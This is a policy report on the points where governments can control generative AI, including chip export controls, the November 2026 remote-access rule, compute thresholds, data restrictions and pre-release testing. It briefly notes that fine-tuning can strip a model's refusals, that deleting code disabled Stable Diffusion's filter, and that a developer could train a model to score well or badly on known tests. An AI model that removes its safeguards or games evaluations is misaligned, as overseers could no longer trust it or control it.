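# Where governments can control generative AI, from chips to open-weight models, and how far the controls work

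## What is a control point, and where do they lie in a model's life?

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, made the technology familiar to the public. Each such product runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted by working through examples.

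The ability that lets a model write useful software also lets it write malicious software. Several developers added extra safeguards to their 2025 models, meaning training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Governments that don't want to rely on developers' assurances need a way to intervene. A control point is a stage in a model's life at which a government can require something, forbid it or withdraw it. For example, a government might refuse a licence to export chips, demand a test before launch, or order a company to switch off a service.

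Much depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and people use it over the internet. An open-weight model is a file that the developer has published for anyone to download.

### Weights, training and distillation

A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units so that the network does slightly better on the next attempt. Each of those strengths is called a weight. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they make a file of 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

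Pre-training, the first and most expensive part, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The total number of arithmetic operations is the model's training compute, which some laws use to trigger extra duties.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A developer fine-tunes a raw model so that it answers questions helpfully and refuses dangerous ones. Fine-tuning takes so much less data and computing than the original training that outsiders who hold the weights can do it too, and they can use it to remove the refusals.

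Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it does not directly advance the best models, but it spreads their abilities quickly. It does not require the teacher's weights, so it works even when they are unpublished.

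### Release is a range

Generative AI models range from closed to open by degrees, though people often talk as if there were only two kinds. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) counts six levels, and five positions on this range matter for a government. In the first, a company uses the model only internally. In the second, it lets in selected partners, such as auditors or a government testing institute. In the third, it hosts the model and offers access through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In the fourth, it publishes the weights. In the fifth, it also publishes the training data and code, so that others could in principle rebuild the model from scratch.

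Few well-known "open" models are fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) notes that a downloadable model may come with only some of its components. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore avoids the term "open source", which overstates how much the public gets to see. The weights matter most for control because they are enough to run and alter the model.

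A single model can also be released in several ways at once. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) gives the example of Stability AI, which offered its image generator Stable Diffusion both through a website called DreamStudio and as a download. An order to close the website would not have stopped the downloads.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates what a developer has made available from what people can actually access. It divides access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run the model. Technical usability covers interfaces, tools and the skill they require. Utility covers what the model is good for once it runs, such as the languages it handles. The paper's figures for early 2025 show that the gap between availability and access can be wide. Running even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B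 on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed about $256,000 worth of chips, but small models distilled from the company's reasoning model R1 ran on a personal computer.

So a large open-weight model is available to everyone but, at first, accessible to fewer people, because running it takes a lot of hardware. Many users rent that hardware from a cloud company, which a government can approach. Under the same framework, a hosted model with a good chat page can be more accessible to an unskilled wrongdoer than a free file that needs a rack of servers.

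### From chips to users

Chipmaking is the stage that depends on the fewest companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nvidia designs over 90 percent of the graphics chips for data centres, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a monitor would have to watch fewer than 20 plants. The chips end up in data centres that are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide drew over 100 megawatts in 2023.

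Training data are much harder for governments to control, because developers take most of their text from the public internet and outsiders rarely learn what was used. Anwar and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that a government could still prohibit or restrict training on particular material, such as some biological data.

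Training happens in the large data centres, where an observer can tell that a big cluster is busy but not what it is producing. Outsiders can see only as much of the testing as the developer allows. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about how developers evaluate the most advanced models, especially those used only internally. After training, the weights sit in storage, where a hacker or a disloyal employee could copy them. A government can demand that developers keep the weights secure, and it has reason to, because a theft takes the model out of the developer's control without anyone having decided to release it.

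The developer decides whether to release a model, and usually does so through a hosting platform, a website where people download weights. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face, the largest such platform, by mid-2025.

The number of actors falls again at hosting (running a model for others), because a few large cloud companies dominate the market. They can suspend an account, ration chips or refuse to run an unlicensed model, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that such measures are already in wide use. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim to make know-your-customer checks compulsory for advanced AI work. Cloud companies would have to verify a customer's identity before serving them, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules.

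Further down the supply chain, the European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer who puts that system into use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the model's provider usually understands the technology best, while the other two know what the system is for and who it might hurt. A regulator who questions only one of them gets only part of this information. The users come last, and they numbered almost a billion by early 2026.

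| Stage | Who acts | Roughly how many | What a government can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip designers and makers, data-centre owners | One dominant firm at several steps; fewer than 20 plants; about 140 very large data centres in 2023 | Plants, shipments, buildings, power use |
| Data | Developers, data-labelling firms, websites | Many thousands | Little, unless the developer discloses it |
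| Training | Developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) | Tens | That a large cluster is running; its purpose only if someone reports it |
| Testing | Developers, government institutes, outside evaluators | Tens | What the developer shows |
| Storage of weights | Developers and their cloud companies | Tens, for frontier models | Very little; a theft may pass unnoticed |
| Release | Developers, hosting platforms | Tens for frontier models, thousands for small ones | Public releases in full; internal use hardly at all |
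| Hosting | Cloud companies, developers | A few large firms and many small ones | Customers and volumes, where the law makes hosts keep records |
| Products | Companies and hobbyists who build on models | Well over 100,000 projects | What is on the market; less of how it works |
| Use | People and organisations | About a billion | Almost nothing directly; hosts may hold logs |

### Four tests of a control point

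A control point can be judged by four tests. It works better when few actors pass through it and when their activity is visible. The third test is whether anyone can stop a person who ignores the rule. The fourth is whether a government can reverse a mistake, including its own, because regulators will sometimes approve a model that turns out to be dangerous and block one that turns out to be harmless.

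Sastry and colleagues applied a similar list to the ingredients of AI, with measurability in place of reversibility. Computing power scored high on every criterion. Data scored low on visibility and concentration of supply. A finished model scored high on concentration, medium on the power to exclude and low on visibility. The difference is largely physical. Two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at once, and whoever holds the chip can cut the other off, whereas a file costs almost nothing to copy.

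GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are useful to compare because Solaiman and colleagues documented how each reached its users. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the mechanics of release have not changed. Before release, they pass the tests about equally well. Each had one developer, needed a large cluster, and sat on private servers where an order to OpenAI or Meta would have taken effect.

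GPT-4 can still be controlled after release because requests go through machines run by OpenAI or a partner. These companies can require an account, limit the number of requests, watch for misuse, block a customer at any time, and lift a block made in error. Their control is imperfect, since a thief could steal the weights and a competitor could train its own model on GPT-4's answers, but a government knows which companies to contact.

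Llama 3.1 405B fails most of the tests within days. Meta offered the model through its own website, Hugging Face, the data-science site Kaggle and various partners. Any of them could take down its copy, which would slow the spread, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. People who run the model on their own hardware do so unobserved. Meta's licences set limits, but Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users ignored an explicit ban in the terms of an earlier Llama model. A government also can no longer count only the actors in its own country. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) write in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that a poor access decision "made *anywhere* creates risks *everywhere*".

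Once a model's weights are public, the remaining control point is the cost of the hardware needed to run it. A user who cannot spend $200,000 on chips has to rent them from a cloud company, which can refuse. *Beyond Training* reports an argument by Alexander that capable open-weight models make this kind of control partly obsolete, because their use no longer runs through a small number of cloud companies. "Partly" is about right for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but it understates the loss of control for a model that runs on a laptop.

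### Early controls and late ones

The early stages of a model's life are narrow and visible, but putting all the controls there involves a trade-off, of which Anwar and colleagues gave an early account. A control near the start affects everything that follows, since nobody can release or misuse a model that nobody trained. It also stops all the harmless things people would have done with the model. A control near the end can target the harmful act but may miss some routes to harm.

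Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, had put the same trade-off into a formula. It amounts to dividing the harm that a measure prevents by the useful activity that it destroys:

(misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of harmless uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught harmless use)

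Suppose, for illustration, that there is one misuse for every thousand harmless uses, and that a misuse does a hundred times as much damage as a harmless use does good. A complete ban stops both, so the ratio of harm prevented to value lost is 0.1. A filter on a hosted model that stops half of the misuses and wrongly stops one percent of the harmless requests scores 5, if being blocked affects both kinds of use equally. Real detectors can do much worse. A tool that OpenAI built to recognise AI-written text caught 26 percent of it and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. A filter with those rates would score about 0.3.

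If each misuse instead does ten thousand times as much damage as a harmless use does good, the ban scores 10 and the good filter 500, so the filter still looks better. But the filter lets through half of the misuses, and if a misuse means a successful biological attack, few governments would accept that in exchange for a good ratio. Anderljung and Hazell therefore reserve restrictions on capabilities for cases where later measures are not enough, where the harm is large, or where the restriction can be narrow.

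The real disagreement is over how often those conditions hold. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, want governments to regulate improper use and leave the development of open models alone, with no liability for developers whose models others abuse. The law treats most tools this way, and the approach spares the great majority of users. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment alone cannot cover the worst risks, because copies of a model run on so little hardware that inspectors will not find them all, and because one small deployment can do large damage, for example by producing a pathogen design that then circulates freely. The second point seems harder to answer, since punishing the user afterwards does not undo the harm.

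Early controls also have gaps. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program, reversed the setting that penalised toxicity, and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It listed over 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. They had built the program from public data and software, and limits on advanced chips or very large training runs would not have affected it. Anderljung and Hazell, who recount the case, put more weight on controls over the chemicals and the companies that synthesise them.

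Governments can combine the two kinds, and some early measures exist mainly to make later ones work. A developer can build in a watermark that lets platforms recognise AI-made images, or keep logs that let the police trace a request. These measures work best while the model stays on somebody's server. Users who downloaded early versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

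## Can governments control who trains a powerful model?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are the most physical of the points where governments can control AI. Few companies make them, the data centres that house them are easy to spot, and every large sale leaves a record in invoices, customs papers and bank loans.

A paper trail helps only if someone investigates it in time. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent computing power to Chinese firms such as Alibaba. US officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China. According to the government's account, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in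 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later.

### American export controls before November 2026

An export control requires a government licence before an item or technology goes to foreign countries or persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Tom's Hardware, President Trump stopped all sales of AI chips to China in April 2025, allowed sales of some weakened chips again in July, and agreed in December to let Nvidia sell its much stronger H200.

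BIS put that last decision into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now judge each licence application for the H200 and similar chips on its merits, instead of presuming that they will refuse it. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that this easier treatment appears to apply only if the chips first enter the United States and incur a 25 percent tariff. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the change could let through up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make itself that year.

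By 31 May about ten Chinese firms had clearance to buy these chips, according to investingLive (2026), but Nvidia had delivered none because Chinese regulators had not given their approval. Sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China remained illegal.

In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply chips to a firm headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another country. But the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy.

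By February 2026, renting computing power from the cloud had become "a path of least resistance", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). How much China rents is uncertain, but King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60 percent.

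### The rule of 16 November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, while public comments remain open until 19 January 2027. Under its main provision, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran or Cuba. BIS will decide applications case by case.

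"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres networked to work as a single unit count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

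The duty continues after the sale, so if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer above the limit two years after buying its chips, the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers, are exempt.

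BIS attached the restriction to the chips, and a data centre has to comply because it holds them or wants more. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export, so Wiley's lawyers read the rule as narrowing the old exception without abolishing it. A Chinese company can still rent computing power below the limit.

The second part of the rule covers five countries where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass chips on: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in these countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt as long as the government receives monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption favours American cloud companies in Johor over their local competitors, and the reports will give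 the government regular information about a large part of the region's chips.

BIS also made two changes that got less attention. It tightened the checks that chip factories must make before they produce advanced chips for designers in restricted countries, which makes it harder for a Chinese firm to have its own designs made abroad. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but nobody enforced. That rule would have required licences for chips worldwide. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes how it would also have required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

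The November rule had commercial effects within weeks. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of figures from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business was delayed or cancelled and that Nvidia told its partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). It is too early to tell whether any Chinese developer has trained less as a result, since the 90 days have not run out.

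### Knowing the customer

To obey the November rule, a data centre must find out who its customers are and who owns them, so BIS has in effect imposed a know-your-customer check through export law. BIS had proposed a more direct check in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. BIS had not finished that rule when the administration changed a year later.

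ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs such a scheme even if it never blocks anyone, because the government cannot tell how its existing rules are failing. That seems right, given how widely estimates of Chinese computing power vary. But an identity check is only as good as the ownership records behind it, and on paper Megaspeed was a Singaporean customer. A cloud company can also see how many chips a client is using and for how long, but not necessarily what the client is doing with them, and many clients pay for that privacy.

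### Chips that report on themselves

Some of this checking could move into the chip. The simplest proposal is location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner said it would be. If the chip doesn't answer, an inspector has a reason to visit, but the method can't show where the chip is.

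Technology for tracking the location of AI chips is close to ready. In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that lets data-centre operators see where their chips are. Installing it is optional, so it is of little use against owners who want to hide their chips' location. ABC News reports that bills before the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

Chips that report or restrict their own use are much further off than the cloud measures already in use, and exist only as designs and prototypes. The proposed chips would count the operations they perform, detect a large training run, or stop working unless a regulator renews their licence. All of them would have to resist tampering by an owner with physical possession of the chip, plenty of time and the budget of a state. New features would also do little to control the millions of chips already installed, except where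 a software update can add them.

Chips that can be tracked or shut down remotely may also be harder to sell, because a buyer who fears that Washington can turn off its data centre has a good reason to choose another supplier, if there is one. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, and argued publicly that building a kill switch into chips would be a gift to hackers.

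### Have chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

Large numbers of restricted chips have reached China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Grunewald concludes that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China.

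Controls can still hinder developers when some chips leak through, because smuggled chips cost more, arrive irregularly and come without the manufacturer's support. Chinese firms' efforts to get them also suggest that the firms could not get what they needed at home. Epoch AI looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

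Chinese chips are the obvious way around the controls, but China makes very little of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent. SemiAnalysis argues that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, if they gave all their advanced capacity to the job. These figures don't measure total computing power, and a die is only the processor part of an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Using Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030.

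The case against the controls rests mostly on what Chinese developers achieved despite them. DeepSeek trained its v3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with the first American restrictions. The final run took less than two months, and the model competed with the best American ones of the time. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the chip shortage forced Chinese researchers to innovate and made them willing to abandon Nvidia's chips and software. On this view, the controls created the competitor they were meant to hold back. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that relaxing the controls doesn't win the market back, since China appears to keep pursuing its own chips either way.

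Some of this is persuasive, but the DeepSeek example is weaker, because a developer who gets more out of each chip would get further still with more chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so better-supplied competitors could use them too. Nobody can directly measure how long the controls delayed China, because nobody can observe what it would have done with unlimited chips from 2022 onwards.

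ChinaTalk put China's stock of computing power at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, counting chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity. A second ChinaTalk analysis, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, started from the work that Chinese companies need to do and got 2.8 million, with a good deal of guesswork. DeepSeek's final training run used less than a thousandth of that. Export controls that leave a country with millions of chips cannot prevent a run of that size.

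A chip shortage probably limits how many experiments a developer can try before the final training run, how large its biggest runs can be, and how many customers it can serve afterwards. The gap in computing power between the United States and China depends heavily on policy. The Institute for Progress estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China that year. If it approved sales of a newer Nvidia chip, the B30A, the advantage would fall below four times. The first figure is a ceiling, because smuggling has not stopped. The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers somewhat by limiting their computing power, but not to have determined which of them could train a capable model.

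### Compute thresholds

Export controls distinguish developers by nationality, whereas compute thresholds impose legal duties on developers whose training runs use more than a set amount of compute.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers planning a training run above it had to tell the government about the training, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though California has since used the same number in a state law. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of that. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this level poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and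 protect the weights. It can argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Neither law required anyone to get permission to train a model. A government can use a threshold of this kind to learn who is training a large model, but it still has to decide what to do about it.

A common estimate of training compute is

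C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For every token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the network makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much, which is another four.

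Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them to process each token. According to Moonshot's technical report, it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12), or about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a third of the European threshold and about 3 percent of the American one. For Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, Moonshot continued training the same base model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens, and the estimated total is still below both thresholds.

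| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND estimate | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US, revoked)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek v3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | No | No |

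A cluster at the November rule's limit, running at 40 percent of peak speed, performs about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. It could repeat Kimi K2's training in just under four months, but it would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to the largest training runs but only a mild one to training a model like Kimi K2.

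Thresholds depend on developers reporting themselves, but a cloud company could check on them using little more than its billing records. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most about 8 × 10^24 16-bit operations, so the provider would not need to look at the data or the model to set an upper limit on the computation. It would need to know about the customer's other rentals, which is another reason for reliable identity checks.

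### What a threshold misses

As training methods improve, developers can train models below a fixed compute threshold that are as capable as those it once caught. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. A government can lower the threshold to keep up, but the rule then covers more and more small developers whose models are far from the frontier.

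Distillation has a similar effect. The 6ND formula includes only the compute used to train the student, not the far larger amount used to train the teacher, so a student can be much more capable than its own compute suggests.

Developers also use a growing share of their computation after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, often many times each, and the developer strengthens whatever led to good answers. The estimates in the table exclude this computation. Lawmakers can count it, and California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Computation at the time of use is harder to account for. A model that works on a question for an hour can solve problems that it couldn't solve in a minute, but training thresholds don't count this extra computation.

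Compute thresholds are still useful. Training compute is easy to calculate and is one of the few things a developer can estimate before a model exists. A threshold works reasonably well for deciding which developers to ask for more information, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who may train a model, because a developer just under the threshold can be as capable as one just over it.

### Controls on training data

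A small model can also be dangerous because of what it has learned. The 2023 order therefore set a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Controlling the data itself would go further.

The laws now in force on training data deal with disclosure. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and a California law has required something similar of generative AI developers since January 2026. Lawmakers were mainly concerned with copyright and privacy. A summary that lists broad categories of sources will not show whether they included a few thousand hazardous documents, and neither law bans the use of such documents.

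Proposed restrictions focus on biology. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a 2026 paper in *Science*, suggests sorting biological data into security levels. Nearly all of it would stay open, but researchers would need approval to use the data that would most help a model predict dangerous traits, such as measurements of how changes to a virus affect its spread.

Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lost little general ability, and further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text did not restore the missing knowledge. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Results for DNA models are less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes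 from across the tree of life, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, but other researchers later restored part of the missing ability with modest extra training on viral sequences.

They could do so because the sequences are public. A government cannot take back data that laboratories around the world have already downloaded, just as it cannot take back a published model. Restrictions are more likely to work on data that don't exist yet. Producing detailed measurements of dangerous viruses requires specialised laboratories, many of which governments already fund and license.

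## Can governments test a model and block it before release?

Between the end of training and release, a model is stored on a few servers that its developer controls. Unless the model is stolen, this is the last time a government can be sure of reaching every copy. The government's options depend on which of four duties it has imposed on the developer.

The lightest duty is to publish a safety plan explaining how the developer looks for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. A duty to notify requires the developer to tell an authority that a model exists or that something has gone wrong with it. A duty to submit to testing lets outsiders examine the model before the public can use it. Only a duty to obtain approval makes the release depend on the government's consent. OpenAI argued for such licensing in 2023, but the idea has lost support since. CSIS's *Toward a Federal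 Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety plans instead.

| Measure | Publish a safety plan | Notify | Submit to testing | Obtain approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Yes | Serious incidents, within 15 days | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes | Serious incidents | Yearly audit of the company, from 2028 | No |
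| EU AI Act, for models posing systemic risk | No | The model itself, and serious incidents | The Commission may test | No |
| US order of June 2026 | No | No | Voluntary | No |
| China's measures of 2023, for public services | No | Yes | Yes | In practice, yes |

China comes closest to requiring approval. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which in practice decides whether the service may launch.

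A government can also give itself the power to suspend models without requiring developers to seek approval before release. If the regulator does nothing, a model stays unreleased under an approval rule but can be released under a suspension power. This may not matter much for a hosted model, because the regulator can still order the developer to switch it off a week later. For an open-weight model, an order that comes a week after release doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

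### The American order of June 2026

In the United States, testing before release has mostly relied on agreements with individual companies. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would give government scientists new models before deployment to check for security flaws. The web page with the details soon disappeared, according to ARY News (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*), and the department did not immediately explain why.

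On 2 June President Trump signed a more general scheme, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the delay to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be.

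The procedure starts with classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together.

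The order also directs the government to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies find and patch software flaws, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models. So the 30 days mainly give defenders a head start. The order sets no standard that a model must meet, and it rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or publishing models.

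The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone grow a dangerous virus would not qualify. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because the tests are classified. They add that foreign developers may not want to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

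### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework on 1 August, the order's deadline. Three days later they presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They do not plan to publish it, so what outsiders know comes from people who attended. Attendees rely partly on memory because officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

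Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an earlier report from 4 August, gives the fullest account of the framework's contents. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a "national security risk", but it doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

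More than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

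There is a decent case for hiding the test questions, since a developer who knows them can train a model to do well or badly on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made this distinction to the Daily Signal. Semafor also found that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

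### Why open-weight models are exempt

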